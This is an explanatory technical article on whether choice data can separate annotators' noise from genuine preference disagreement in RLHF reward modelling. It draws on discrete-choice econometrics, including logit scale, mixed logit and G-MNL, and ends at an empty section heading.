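# Separating scale heterogeneity from preference disagreement among annotators of AI output

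## What are the possible reasons why two people choose different AI answers?

Developers of language models ask people, called annotators, to compare a model's answers, then train the model further on their choices. Annotators often disagree. Two annotators may want different things from an answer, which is called preference disagreement or taste heterogeneity. They may also want the same things and differ only in how much randomness enters their choices. Choice econometrics, the branch of economics that infers what people value from what they choose, calls this scale heterogeneity. Developers should treat the two differently, but both can produce similar voting records.

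MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other is 53 words long and begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the pair as an example of a disputed comparison. Four annotators judged each pair in the dataset, and each either called a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four held a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers, and the dataset also records how long each took. Suppose, as an invented example, that the annotators split two against two on the necklace answers.

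An annotator who chose the short answer may have done so through carelessness or inattention. Carelessness is a habit of clicking through the whole batch with little regard for what the answers contain, for example by always choosing the one on the right. Inattention is a temporary lapse by someone who judges most pairs with care but, on this one, perhaps stopped reading the long answer closely around the third factor. Survey researchers often use the two words interchangeably, but a developer needs to distinguish them when deciding whether to discard one vote or everything a person ever submitted.

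Perhaps she saw little difference in quality between the two answers, since neither opens by naming a metal. Her preference would then be weak, and she might vote for the long one next week. At the extreme, she has no opinion and answers only because the form requires it. Political scientists call this a non-attitude.

Annotators may also interpret the question they are asked differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, so people with the same tastes can choose different answers.

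The annotator may also value brevity more than coverage, both on this pair and on similar ones, and still do so next month. Zhang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and classify the pair under verbosity. However, their label relies on researchers reading the two texts, and researchers can only identify what people might sensibly differ about that way, not why this annotator chose the answer she did.

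*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators of text, groups the sources of disagreement by whether they arise in the data, the task or the annotator. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only from systematic variation. Systematic variation can come from carelessness as well as from values. For example, a model could learn that an annotator always clicks the answer on the right, but this habit doesn't show which answer the annotator thinks is better.

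### From votes to a reward model

The votes matter because developers use them to train language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains the language model to imitate good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the developer then collects comparisons. The developer uses these to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

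In that last step, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores many answers that none of them has seen. It applies whatever it learned from their votes, including the effects of their carelessness, to all of those answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that when several people have judged the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice. The necklace vote has no majority, so a developer could drop the pair, call it a tie, or keep all four votes as separate pieces of evidence. A developer who keeps all four needs some account of how a vote relates to a score.

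### A model of one vote

The account nearly everyone uses comes from the study of discrete choice, meaning a choice from a short list of options. Train's examples in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* include a customer choosing among competing products, a student marking a multiple-choice test, and a survey respondent picking a number from 1 to 5. In a random utility model, each option's value to the person is the sum of two parts. One part comes from features an analyst can measure. The other is an error, which covers everything else, such as a misread line, a passing mood, or a feature nobody thought to measure. The person picks the option with the highest total.

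Write the difference in features between answer A and answer B as a list of numbers, d. The taste weights, β, express how much the person cares about each feature relative to the others, and β·d multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. Assume further that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Mathematicians like it here because the difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, which gives the probability of choosing A a short formula, the two-option logit:

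P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λβ·d))

The remaining symbol, λ, is the scale, a positive number that multiplies all of a person's taste weights. A high scale means little noise. Some papers hold the noise fixed and multiply the value by λ, while others give the error its own size parameter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, gives the Gumbel error a size τ, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1/τ.

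Two features are enough for the necklace pair: how many useful considerations an answer covers, and its length. Length is a realistic choice because in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), where annotators justified their choices in writing, 31.2% of the preferences had a stated reason related to verbosity. Suppose the long answer covers four more considerations and is three hundred words longer, and an annotator gives each consideration a weight of 0.5 and each extra hundred words a weight of −0.3. Then β·d is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, and with λ = 1 she picks the long answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 0.75.

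If only the scale changes, she still weighs coverage against length in the same proportion, but she picks the long answer 55% of the time at λ = 0.2 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 5. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, states the limits for any number of options. As the scale falls to zero, all options become equally likely, and as it grows without bound, the person always takes the best one.

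A difference in taste, unlike a difference in λ, can reverse which answer an annotator favors. A second annotator might have λ = 1 and the same weight on coverage as the first, but a weight of −1.0 on each extra hundred words. His β·d is then −1, and he picks the long answer with probability 0.27. No value of λ would raise that probability above one half, because λ is positive and β·d would stay negative. He differs from the first annotator in the direction of his weights, that is, their ratios and signs.

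The two-against-two vote could result from either kind of difference, or from chance among annotators who don't differ. Four annotators who share the first set of weights, with λ = 1 and independent errors, would split evenly about 21% of the time. If instead all four choose with very little noise (λ = 5), and two hold the first set of weights and two the second, they would split evenly about 98% of the time. Choices on many pairs would give more information than choices on one, but λ and β enter the formula only as a product, so we still couldn't separate noise from strength of preference using choices alone.

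Carelessness and inattention are better described by a lapse rate, the share of choices an annotator makes without regard to the content, than by the scale λ. A low λ causes errors mainly when the two answers are close in quality, and its effect shrinks as one becomes plainly better. But an annotator who has not read the answers is as likely to get an easy pair wrong as a hard one.

The randomness does not have to be a mistake. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a second derivation, which reaches a formula of the same family by assuming that a person weighs the expected reward of an option against a penalty for departing from some default behaviour. The penalty may represent a limited capacity to process information or a dislike of ambiguity. On this reading, a low λ describes someone who finds careful comparison difficult, rather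 than someone who errs at random.

### The same formula in reward learning

Replacing λβ·d with the difference between two scores, r_A − r_B, turns the logit into the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Reward models use this model, and training searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in features, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey. The features are the numbers a language model uses to represent a text internally (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), which are much harder to interpret than features like coverage and length. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

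The standard version also assumes that the same scoring function applies to every annotator. It ignores who cast each vote, so it treats the votes as if they all came from one person who is sometimes inconsistent.

Researchers have modeled differences between annotators in more than one way. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate set of taste weights but the same noise level. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead keep one reward function for everyone and let a multiplier on it, which they call rationality, vary with what they know about the annotator. They also allow the multiplier to be negative, for annotators who tend to prefer the worse answer. However, a negative multiplier reverses every weight, so it describes a difference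 in taste, or sabotage, and hardly a difference in noise.

The original papers use different symbols for λ, which can confuse readers who consult them. Liu, Lu and Sun write σ, and much of the reward-model literature writes β, which choice econometrics commonly reserves for the taste weights.

The word "scale" is even more confusing because many annotators rate answers on a slider. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers by moving a marker between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. On such a slider, some people spread their ratings from end to end, some stay near the middle, and some are generous throughout. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, calls these differences "scale heterogeneity" too, and models them with a slope and an offset for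 each annotator.

How a person uses the rating scale is different from λ. If one person rates the two necklace answers 90 and 20, and another rates them 60 and 50, both prefer the same answer and would cast the same vote in a pairwise comparison. Raj proves that as long as an annotator's slope is positive, stretching or shifting the ratings cannot change which answer is rated higher. A change in λ does change how often the annotator chooses each answer. "Scale" on its own here means λ.

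### Why the diagnosis matters

If the necklace vote split because of noise, a simple remedy is to collect more votes. Suppose everyone shares the first annotator's weights, so that each independent vote favours the long answer with probability 0.75. A majority of nine votes would then favour it about 95% of the time. Filtering out annotators who do not read the answers would also help.

Collecting more votes does not resolve a difference in values. If 55% of annotators firmly want brevity and 45% firmly want coverage, a larger sample makes it more certain that brevity wins but leaves the 45% just as dissatisfied. Someone has to decide whose preference the model should serve. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists the options: an average over everybody, the preferences of a subgroup, a separate model of each person's preferences, or a compromise that holds up across groups. Given suitable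 data, better statistics can estimate any of these, but they do not determine which one to use.

When annotators disagree, a developer who mistakes a minority's values for noise will filter the minority out and record an improvement in data quality. The opposite mistake, treating carelessness as a difference in values, may lead the developer to build a personalised reward model around an annotator's habit of choosing the answer on the right.

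Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each kind of response. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the task design where people make up a preference on the spot, and repair the question or screen the annotators where the measurement itself has failed. They recommend pluralistic methods, which try to represent several sets of values at once, only for genuine preferences. They also consider the objection that a rich enough noise model, with extra parameters for annotators and items, could account for all these kinds of response. They reply that such models exist, but that the kinds of response need different treatment, and a single noise distribution doesn't separate responses that carry no information about values from those that carry some. The reply seems right at least for badly worded questions, because adding parameters to a model doesn't fix the wording.

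Their argument also shows a limit of random utility models. On their account, an annotator who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that one can measure and defensibly train on. But the choices might instead vary with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers, and a random utility model alone cannot distinguish these cases.

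## Why can choices alone not separate noise from strength of preference?

Suppose an annotator judges many pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, with answer A always one unit ahead, and she picks A 73% of the time. She might give the feature a weight of 1 (β = 1) and choose with a scale of 1 (λ = 1). Or the feature might matter twice as much to her (β = 2) while her choices are twice as noisy (λ = 0.5). The two-option logit gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, in both cases because it uses only the product λβ.

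Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, write this product as θ = λβ. An analyst can estimate only θ from the choices.

More votes from the same annotator don't help. The likelihood, meaning the probability a model gives to everything she actually chose, is a product with one term for each pair t:

L = ∏ₜ 1 / (1 + exp(−sₜ λβ·dₜ))

Here sₜ is +1 if she chose A and −1 if she chose B. If we multiply every taste weight by a positive number and divide λ by the same number, no term changes, so infinitely many combinations of λ and β fit her record equally well. The standard error of θ falls from about 0.23 after 100 votes like these to about 0.02 after 10,000, but λ could still be 0.1 or 10.

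Choices alone can't separate noise from strength of preference because value has no natural unit. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) write the total value of an option as β·x + ε/λ, where x lists the option's features, ε is a random error with fixed variance, and a larger λ means less noise. Multiplying every total by λ gives λβ·x + ε and doesn't change which one is largest, so both versions predict the same choices. With Gumbel errors, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.57 for the annotator whose weight is 2 and 1.28 for the annotator whose weight is 1. The first annotator's preference and noise are both twice as large, so the two annotators have the same probability of choosing each option.

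Analysts usually deal with this by setting λ to 1. Hess and Rose point out that this amounts to estimating the product, θ. A published table of "taste weights" from a logit model is therefore a table of θ. The scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model absorb the annotators' noise in the same way.

Hess and Rose mention that one way to separate β from λ is to use a formula in which value isn't a simple weighted sum. For example, if β were an exponent on length, it would control how quickly extra words become tiresome, and we could infer the shape of that curve from choices. However, any number that multiplies the whole value would still trade off against λ, so we would learn more about the annotator's tastes but not how strong they are.

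### What choices do reveal

An analyst can still recover the ratio of two weights, because λ cancels out of it. The annotator in the necklace example gave a weight of 0.5 to each useful consideration and −0.3 to each extra hundred words. With enough of her votes, the analyst will estimate those weights multiplied by her scale. The estimates will be 0.5 and −0.3 if her scale is 1, 0.1 and −0.06 if it is 0.2, and 2.5 and −1.5 if it is 5. In every case the analyst can work out that she prefers an answer with another hundred words if they add more than 0.6 of a consideration.

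The second annotator has a weight of −1.0 on each extra hundred words, so he wants at least two considerations in return. The long necklace answer offers four considerations for three hundred words, or about 1.3 per hundred, which is enough for her but not for him. With enough votes, this difference shows up however noisy either of them is. Economists use the same method when they divide the weight on a feature by the weight on price and call the result willingness to pay.

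Scaling by λ also leaves signs unchanged, because λ is positive. This kind of noise may lead an annotator to pick the answer she values less on a particular vote, but not most of the time.

The same is true with more than two options. *Confound It! That Pesky Little Scale Constant Messes Up Our Convenient Assumptions* (Louviere and Eagle, 2006) gives the example of a traveller choosing among three buses that differ in travel time and fare. With a scale of 1, the traveller picks them with probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%. With a scale of 0.2, the probabilities are 37%, 33% and 30%, so the order is the same but the choice is almost random.

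This guarantee covers only the noise that λ describes. Suppose an annotator would choose A 75% of the time if she read every pair, but on half of the pairs she clicks the answer on the right without reading. If B is always on the right, she chooses A only 37.5% of the time, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that she prefers B. Showing the answers in random positions would raise that rate to 62.5%.

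### An old warning

In a paper for a market research conference, Louviere and Eagle trace the problem to a 1985 textbook, *Discrete Choice Analysis* by Ben-Akiva and Lerman, and to a 1993 article by Swait and Louviere on comparing logit models. The 1993 article introduced a well-known test for data sets that may differ in noise.

Many researchers have modeled differences between people with the mixed logit, in which taste weights vary across people according to a distribution that the analyst estimates. They usually interpret that distribution as differences in taste, which is safe only if everyone's choices are equally noisy, because the distribution describes θ, which reflects both taste and noise.

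Louviere and Eagle illustrate the danger with ten invented travellers who share the same weight on travel time and the same weight on fare, but whose scales run from 0.2 to 2. An analyst would estimate weights on travel time from −0.3 to −3.0, which, taken alone, suggest that some travellers mind a long journey ten times as much as others. The estimated weights on fare run from −0.2 to −2.0. For every traveller, the weight on time is 1.5 times the weight on fare, so they all make the same trade-off between time and money.

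Fiebig and colleagues state that differences in scale look exactly like differences in taste in which all of a person's weights grow or shrink in proportion. They add that, because scale is positive, each weight must have the same sign for everyone if people differ only in scale. So if some people like long answers and others dislike them, they must differ in more than noise.

One remedy Louviere and Eagle propose is to collect enough choices from each person to estimate a separate model for them. In one of their experiments, 20 people each saw 32 sets of four flights described by ten features, and ranked the flights by repeatedly picking the best and the worst. People whose models fitted their choices badly also tended to have weights on fare close to zero. Louviere and Eagle take this as evidence that much of the apparent difference in taste was a difference in noise.

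I don't think the evidence alone can support that conclusion, because the logit also predicts a poor fit for someone who cares little about any of the features. Her θ would be small and her choices hard to predict, even if she concentrated as hard as everyone else. The individual models are still useful because they give each person's ratios without assuming anything about how tastes vary in the population.

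### One vote from each person

A different problem arises when a developer has many annotators but only one vote from each. Suppose 1,000 people vote once on the same pair and 70% choose A. Here are three populations that would produce this result:

| Population | How people choose | Value of λβ·d |
|---|---|---|
| Shared leaning | Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 0.85 for everyone |
| Firm disagreement | 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | Very large, with opposite signs |
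| Unequal noise | Half choose at random and half choose A with probability 0.9 | 0 for half, 2.2 for the other half |

As with the necklace pair, the right response depends on which population the votes came from, but we cannot tell which from the votes. When each person votes once, the chance that a randomly chosen person picks A is the average of everyone's probabilities of picking A, which is 0.7 in all three populations. A split of 700 votes for A and 300 for B is therefore equally likely in each, and this would remain true with a million voters. Any other mixture of people whose probabilities average 0.7 would fit equally well. A second independent vote from each person would help distinguish the populations, because people who always choose A would choose it again, while people who choose at random would often switch.

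### How pooling makes disagreement look like noise

Because the standard reward model has one set of scores for all annotators, it treats some of their disagreement as noise.

Suppose everyone gives a weight of 1 to each extra useful consideration. Half of them like brevity and give a weight of 2 to each hundred words saved, while the other half like detail and give it a weight of −2. Answer A covers one more consideration than B and is a hundred words shorter. For people who like brevity, the difference in utility is 1 + 2 = 3, so 95% of them choose A. For people who like detail, it is 1 − 2 = −1, so 27% choose A.

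The average difference in utility is +1. If everyone had that difference, 73% would vote for A. The actual vote is the average of 95% and 27%, or 61%. A logit model that assumes everyone is alike reproduces that vote with a difference of only 0.45, less than half the true average. The model therefore describes everyone as slightly preferring A and often choosing B by accident, which is true of nobody in the population.

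The estimate shrinks because the logit curve flattens. People who already choose A 95% of the time can't raise A's share of the vote much by preferring it more strongly. If the difference for people who like brevity rose from 3 to 10, the average difference would rise from 1 to 4.5, but A's share of the vote would rise only from 61% to 63%.

Pooling can also hide what people disagree about. Annotators in this population care more about length than coverage, but some prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones. When two answers are equally long, everyone has a difference of +1 in favour of the one with better coverage, and 73% choose it. When the lengths differ by a hundred words, only 61% choose it, whichever answer is longer. An analyst who saw only these totals might wrongly conclude that nobody cares about length and that annotators become less reliable when lengths differ.

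Fiebig and colleagues write a person's taste weights as the population average, β, plus a personal deviation, η. The value of an option with features x is then β·x + (η·x + ε), where ε is random error. A model that estimates only the average has to treat everything in the brackets as error, including the personal deviations. The more two answers differ on a feature that people disagree about, the larger this combined error becomes.

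The same effect complicates some of the evidence that noise varies. Louviere and Eagle analysed 44 experiments on pizza deliveries and island holidays, with 100 people in each. They found that scale fell as the options had more features and differed more from one another. Their interpretation, that people choose less consistently when the task is more complex, is plausible. However, they assumed that everyone had the same taste weights. Options that differ in more ways also give people more to disagree about, so some of what they measured as noise may have been disagreement.

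The average of +1 cannot be treated as the true strength of the population's preference, however, because +3 and −1 are each the product of a scale and a strength of preference. People who like brevity might have a preference of strength 1 for A and a scale of 3, while people who like detail have a preference of strength 1 for B and a scale of 1. The votes would be the same, but the average preference would be zero, and A would win only because its supporters choose more consistently.

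### Why several choices per person are needed

Collecting single votes from many people on many different pairs can in principle avoid these problems, because a population with varied tastes produces a slightly different pattern of votes from a uniform one as the differences between answers grow. But the two patterns are hard to tell apart in practice.

Two hypothetical populations judge answers that differ on a single feature. In the first, everyone gives the feature the same weight, θ = 0.88. In the second, θ is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so some people care about the feature several times as much as others. When two answers differ by up to two units on the feature, the predicted vote shares in the two populations differ by at most about 1.5 percentage points. A developer would need nearly 4,000 votes at a single feature difference for a gap of that size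 to reach two standard errors.

Fiebig and colleagues note that a mixed logit can formally be estimated from one choice per person, but only because a mixture of normal and Gumbel errors may fit the data slightly better than Gumbel errors alone. The estimate of how much tastes vary therefore depends on the errors having exactly the assumed shape. According to Fiebig and colleagues, Harris and Keane (1999) showed that the likelihood is extremely flat in this situation, so very different amounts of taste variation fit the data almost equally well.

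Pairs in which one answer is far better would separate the two populations more clearly. About 2% of people in the varied population have a negative θ, so the vote would level off just below 98% instead of approaching 100%. But a uniform population that answers about 5% of pairs without reading them would level off at the same point.

Several choices from the same person show which choices go together, which single votes cannot show. If the people who choose the shorter answer on one pair also tend to choose it on the next, and others consistently choose the longer one, the population disagrees about length. Pooled vote totals would be the same with or without this pattern.

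A handful of choices still gives only an imprecise estimate of any one person's θ. If an annotator has θ = 1 and the answers differ by one unit, the standard error of θ is about 0.56 after 16 choices and 0.40 after 32, the numbers of choices per person in the two simulated datasets that Fiebig and colleagues use to check their model. Analysts therefore often estimate the distribution of weights across everyone, as in the mixed logit, rather than relying on a separate estimate for each person.

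That distribution gives some evidence about the source of the differences. Hess and Rose quote an argument by Scarpa and colleagues (2008) that if people differ only in scale, all of their weights must be perfectly correlated. If the correlation is weaker, tastes must differ as well. But correlation alone doesn't show that people differ in scale, because weights can also be correlated when people who like one feature tend to like another. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, likewise treat scale as one of several sources of correlation. The generalized multinomial logit (G-MNL) is meant to separate scale from taste by giving each person a random scale as well as random taste weights.

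Collecting more votes from each annotator also does not separate noise from strength of preference. Suppose a developer has thousands of votes from each of two people, and estimates weights of 0.5 on coverage and −0.3 on length for one, and 0.25 and −0.15 for the other. Both make the same trade-off, but the second may be noisier or may care half as much about both features. The predicted votes are the same either way. The distinction matters if the developer adds up the weights to decide what the group wants, because the first annotator then counts for twice as much as the second, possibly only because she was less tired.

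## Does the generalized multinomial logit model separate noise from taste?

Many analysts have used G-MNL to try to measure scale and taste separately. It combines the mixed logit with the scale-only logit, in which people share the same tastes and differ only in λ.

### Building the model

In a mixed logit, person n has the weights

θₙ = β + ηₙ

with β again the population average and ηₙ the personal deviation. The analyst chooses a shape for the deviations, usually the normal bell curve, and estimates how widely they spread. Suppose the weight on an extra hundred words averages −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 27% of annotators then have a positive weight and prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. Deviations on different features can also go together, for example if annotators who value coverage tend to put up with length. Ten features have 45 such correlations,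 and many analysts set them all to zero to keep the model small.

Nobody observes an annotator's ηₙ, so the computer draws many values of η from the assumed distribution, calculates how probable the annotator's whole series of choices would be under each one, and averages those probabilities. Fiebig and colleagues used 500 draws. The analyst then searches for the average weights and the spread that make all the annotators' choices most probable.

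The scale-only logit replaces the deviations with a single multiplier:

θₙ = λₙβ

In the necklace example, β is 0.5 for each useful consideration and −0.3 for each extra hundred words. A person with λ = 2 has weights of 1.0 and −0.6 and makes the same trade-off between them as everyone else.

Because λ must be positive, Fiebig and colleagues give it a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve:

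λₙ = exp(−τ²/2 + τzₙ)

Here zₙ is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and τ measures how much scale varies between people. If τ = 0, everyone is equally noisy. The term −τ²/2 holds the average λ at 1. The analyst has to fix the average at some value, because only the product of λ and β affects the choices. In one of their data sets, Fiebig and colleagues estimated τ at 0.45. By their calculation, this scales a person's weights up by 57% at the 90th percentile of scale and down by 46% at the 10th.

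G-MNL includes both the multiplier and the deviations:

θₙ = λₙβ + γηₙ + (1 − γ)λₙηₙ

The extra parameter, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much λ scales a person's deviation from the population average. An annotator with λ = 2 might dislike length more than average, with a deviation of −0.2 from a population average weight of −0.3. If γ = 0, λ multiplies both the average and the deviation, so her weight on length is 2 × (−0.3 − 0.2) = −1.0. If γ = 1, λ multiplies only the average, so her weight is 2 × (−0.3) − 0.2 = −0.8.

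This changes what λ means. If her view of coverage is average, her weight on it is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 in both cases. With γ = 0, she wants one consideration for every extra hundred words, just as she would with λ = 1. With γ = 1, she wants only 0.8 of a consideration, so raising her λ changes her trade-off as well as her consistency. Hess and Rose point out that λ is no longer a scale in the traditional sense once γ is above zero. Fortunately, Fiebig and colleagues usually found small values of γ, and in five of their ten data sets the estimate was zero.

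If τ = 0, G-MNL becomes the mixed logit, and if individual taste deviations are all zero, it becomes the scale-only logit. An analyst can therefore fit all three models to the same choices and check whether a random scale improves the fit.

### Ten choice experiments

Fiebig and colleagues ran this comparison on ten experiments in which people chose among hypothetical medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery services, holidays or charge cards. Each person made between 4 and 32 choices. A larger model can always fit at least as well as a smaller model nested within it, so they used information criteria, which reward fit and penalize each extra parameter. The Bayes criterion (BIC) and the consistent Akaike criterion (CAIC) penalize extra parameters more than the ordinary Akaike criterion (AIC) does.

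A model with random scale had the best BIC and CAIC in all ten data sets. This was G-MNL in seven and the scale-only logit in three. Fiebig and colleagues still reported a random-scale model as best in all ten in the version they published in 2010. On AIC, however, the mixed logit was slightly better than the random-scale models in the two charge-card experiments.

In one experiment, Ashkenazi Jews, who have a relatively high chance of carrying Tay–Sachs disease, chose between a test for that disease, a test for cystic fibrosis, both tests or neither. Fit is usually measured by log-likelihood, and values closer to zero are better. The ordinary logit had a log-likelihood of −3,717. Adding a random scale, which takes one parameter, improved this to −3,223. The mixed logit, with 66 more parameters than the ordinary logit, reached −2,500, and G-MNL, with two more parameters than the mixed logit,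 improved on that by 20.

The estimate of τ fell as the models allowed more variation in taste. It was above 1.1 in the scale-only logit, 0.64 when people could also differ in their general leaning towards each option, and 0.45 in G-MNL, where every taste could vary. Some of the apparent difference in noise was therefore better described as a difference in taste. The results do not show that the remaining 0.45 reflects only differences in noise.

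Fiebig and colleagues also calculated how much of the total improvement in fit they could get from random scale alone. It was 71% for mobile phones, 40% to 66% for the medical tests, and 13% to 23% for pizza, holidays and charge cards. They tentatively suggest that noise varies more between people when the options are hard to evaluate. However, the scale-only logit can describe differences between people only as differences in scale, so it will absorb any differences in taste that look roughly like a common multiplier. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the heterogeneity is noise.

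### What the simulations test

Fiebig and colleagues also checked whether G-MNL could recover a known value of τ. They took the options from an experiment on cervical screening and invented 79 respondents who made 32 choices each. They used G-MNL with τ = 0.890 to generate 20 data sets of these choices, then fitted the model to each. The average estimate was 0.891. In a second set of simulations, 331 invented respondents made 16 choices each between holidays, with τ = 1.0, and the average estimate was 0.968. The spread of tastes was harder to recover. In the holiday simulations, the model significantly overestimated it for six of the eight features.

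In other simulations, BIC wrongly favoured a model with random scale in 5 of 40 data sets where scale did not vary, and AIC did so in 19. BIC missed the variation in scale in 7 of 40 data sets where both scale and taste varied.

These results show that the estimation procedure works when its assumptions hold. In every simulated population where tastes varied, the deviations followed a normal distribution, as the model assumes. The analyst therefore only had to distinguish normally distributed weights from weights that had also been multiplied by a lognormal variable. The multiplication puts more people close to the centre and more at the extremes, and the analyst can detect this difference with enough choices per person.

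A harder test would use a population in which everyone is equally noisy but tastes are not normally distributed. We can build one by replacing each invented respondent with a person who has λ = 1 and whose tastes are the respondent's final weights θₙ, which came from her λₙ and her deviations. The two people have the same probability of choosing each option on any question. If we fitted G-MNL to the new population's choices, we would again estimate τ at about 0.89, although everyone in it has the same scale.

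More respondents or more choices wouldn't help, because the two populations behave identically. In statistics, data identify a quantity when different values of it would lead to different data. The choices identify τ as a description of the shape of the weights, given that the deviations are normal, but they don't identify it as a measure of noise.

An analyst who knew that tastes were normally distributed could still interpret τ as variation in scale, but it is hard to see how anyone would know this. In 2008, Louviere and colleagues estimated a separate model for each person and found that the weights departed substantially from a normal distribution, which Fiebig and colleagues cite as a reason for developing G-MNL. However, those weights are estimates of the product θ, so they would look the same whether people had normal tastes and different scales or equal scales and non-normal tastes.

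### The general objection

Hess and Rose argue that every attempt of this kind fails for the same reason. A mixed logit already estimates the distribution of θ. If the analyst lets the weights correlate, that distribution can include differences in scale, because a person with a high λ has larger weights on everything. A model with separate random terms for λ and β also gives a distribution for θ, which is the product of the two.

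If the two distributions of θ have the same shape, the analyst has written one model in two ways, and both versions fit the choices equally well. If the shapes differ, the model with a random scale may fit better, but only because its distribution of θ happens to suit the data. Either way, the fit does not show that people differ in noise.

Hess and Rose go through the four results that an analyst might get:

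| Where the model finds variation | Tempting conclusion | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In neither scale nor taste | The measured features explain all the differences between people | The assumed distributions may be too restrictive, and this result is extremely rare in practice |
| In scale only | People differ only in noise | λ may have absorbed differences in taste that the assumed distributions could not describe |
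| In taste only | Everyone is equally noisy | Differences in scale may have ended up in the correlations between taste weights |
| In both | The model has separated noise from taste | The product of two distributions can take more shapes than the usual mixed logit, so the better fit may come from the shape |

Analysts hope for the last result, which Fiebig and colleagues obtained in seven of their ten data sets.

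### A test on Danish travellers

Hess and Rose illustrate the argument with a Danish survey from 2004. It contains 17,020 choices by 2,197 people, who each compared two routes up to eight times. The routes differed only in travel time and cost.

Adding a random scale λ to the ordinary logit improved the log-likelihood by 1,121 units, a very large gain for one parameter. But the value of an hour's travel time, which is the ratio of the time weight to the money weight, fell from 37.91 to 8.65 Danish kroner. Since λ cancels out of each person's ratio, such a drop would be surprising if people differed only in noise. The estimated spread of λ was also implausible. A traveller one standard deviation above the median (on the logarithmic scale) would weigh both time and money about 43 times as heavily as the median traveller. Hess and Rose explain that this model imposes a perfect correlation between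 the two weights, so the spread of λ has to account for all the differences between people.

They then let tastes vary as well, using either normal or lognormal weights, with and without correlations between them. These are the log-likelihoods:

| Taste weights | Without random scale | With random scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
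| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The gain of about 300 units with normal weights, which looks like strong evidence that people differ in scale, almost disappears with correlated lognormal weights. The estimated spread of λ is then small and statistically insignificant.

Multiplying two lognormal variables gives another lognormal variable, because taking logarithms turns the product θ = λβ into a sum, log θ = log λ + log β, and the sum of two normal variables is normal. A random λ therefore leaves the weights lognormal and only adds τ² to the variance of each log weight and to the covariance between them. With two features, the choices can determine two variances and a covariance. The correlated model with random scale describes these three quantities with four parameters, so infinitely many combinations fit equally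 well. The models are formally the same, so the gain of 2.8 units, which would normally matter, comes from approximating the likelihood with a limited number of draws.

The same equivalence explains the third row of the table. Independent lognormal weights with a random scale fit as well as correlated weights without a random scale (−9,326.5 against −9,326.7) because both describe the same distribution.

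We can also use their estimates to calculate how differently the two models with lognormal weights and random scale would divide the same variation. In the model with independent tastes, the variance of log λ is 3.44 and the total variance of the log weight on time is 3.61, so scale would account for 95% of the differences in how much people mind a long journey. In the model with correlated tastes, the variance of log λ is 0.014 and scale would account for less than 1%, though the choices support both figures equally well.

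Both models give nearly the same trade-off between time and money. In each of them, and in the correlated lognormal model without random scale, a traveller one standard deviation above the median would pay between 4.6 and 4.7 times as much as the median traveller to save an hour. The model with independent lognormal weights and no random scale gives 7.7. Because it cannot let both weights rise together, it exaggerates the differences in the ratio, as Hess and Rose predict for models that leave out correlation. The choices therefore contain a lot of information about taste, which an analyst can extract without deciding how much of the remaining variation is noise.

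The example suits lognormal weights unusually well because almost everyone prefers a faster, cheaper route. A lognormal variable is always positive, so after the analyst reverses the signs of time and cost, nobody in the model can prefer a slower or more expensive route. With normal weights, the estimates from the correlated model without random scale imply that about 37% of travellers would rather take longer to arrive.

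Some annotators like long answers and others like short ones. A lognormal weight on length would rule out one of these groups, so an analyst would probably choose a normal distribution. Multiplying a normally distributed weight by a random λ would change the shape of its distribution. The model might well then fit better and return a large τ, but this could be simply because the annotators' tastes were not normally distributed.

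### What related models can capture

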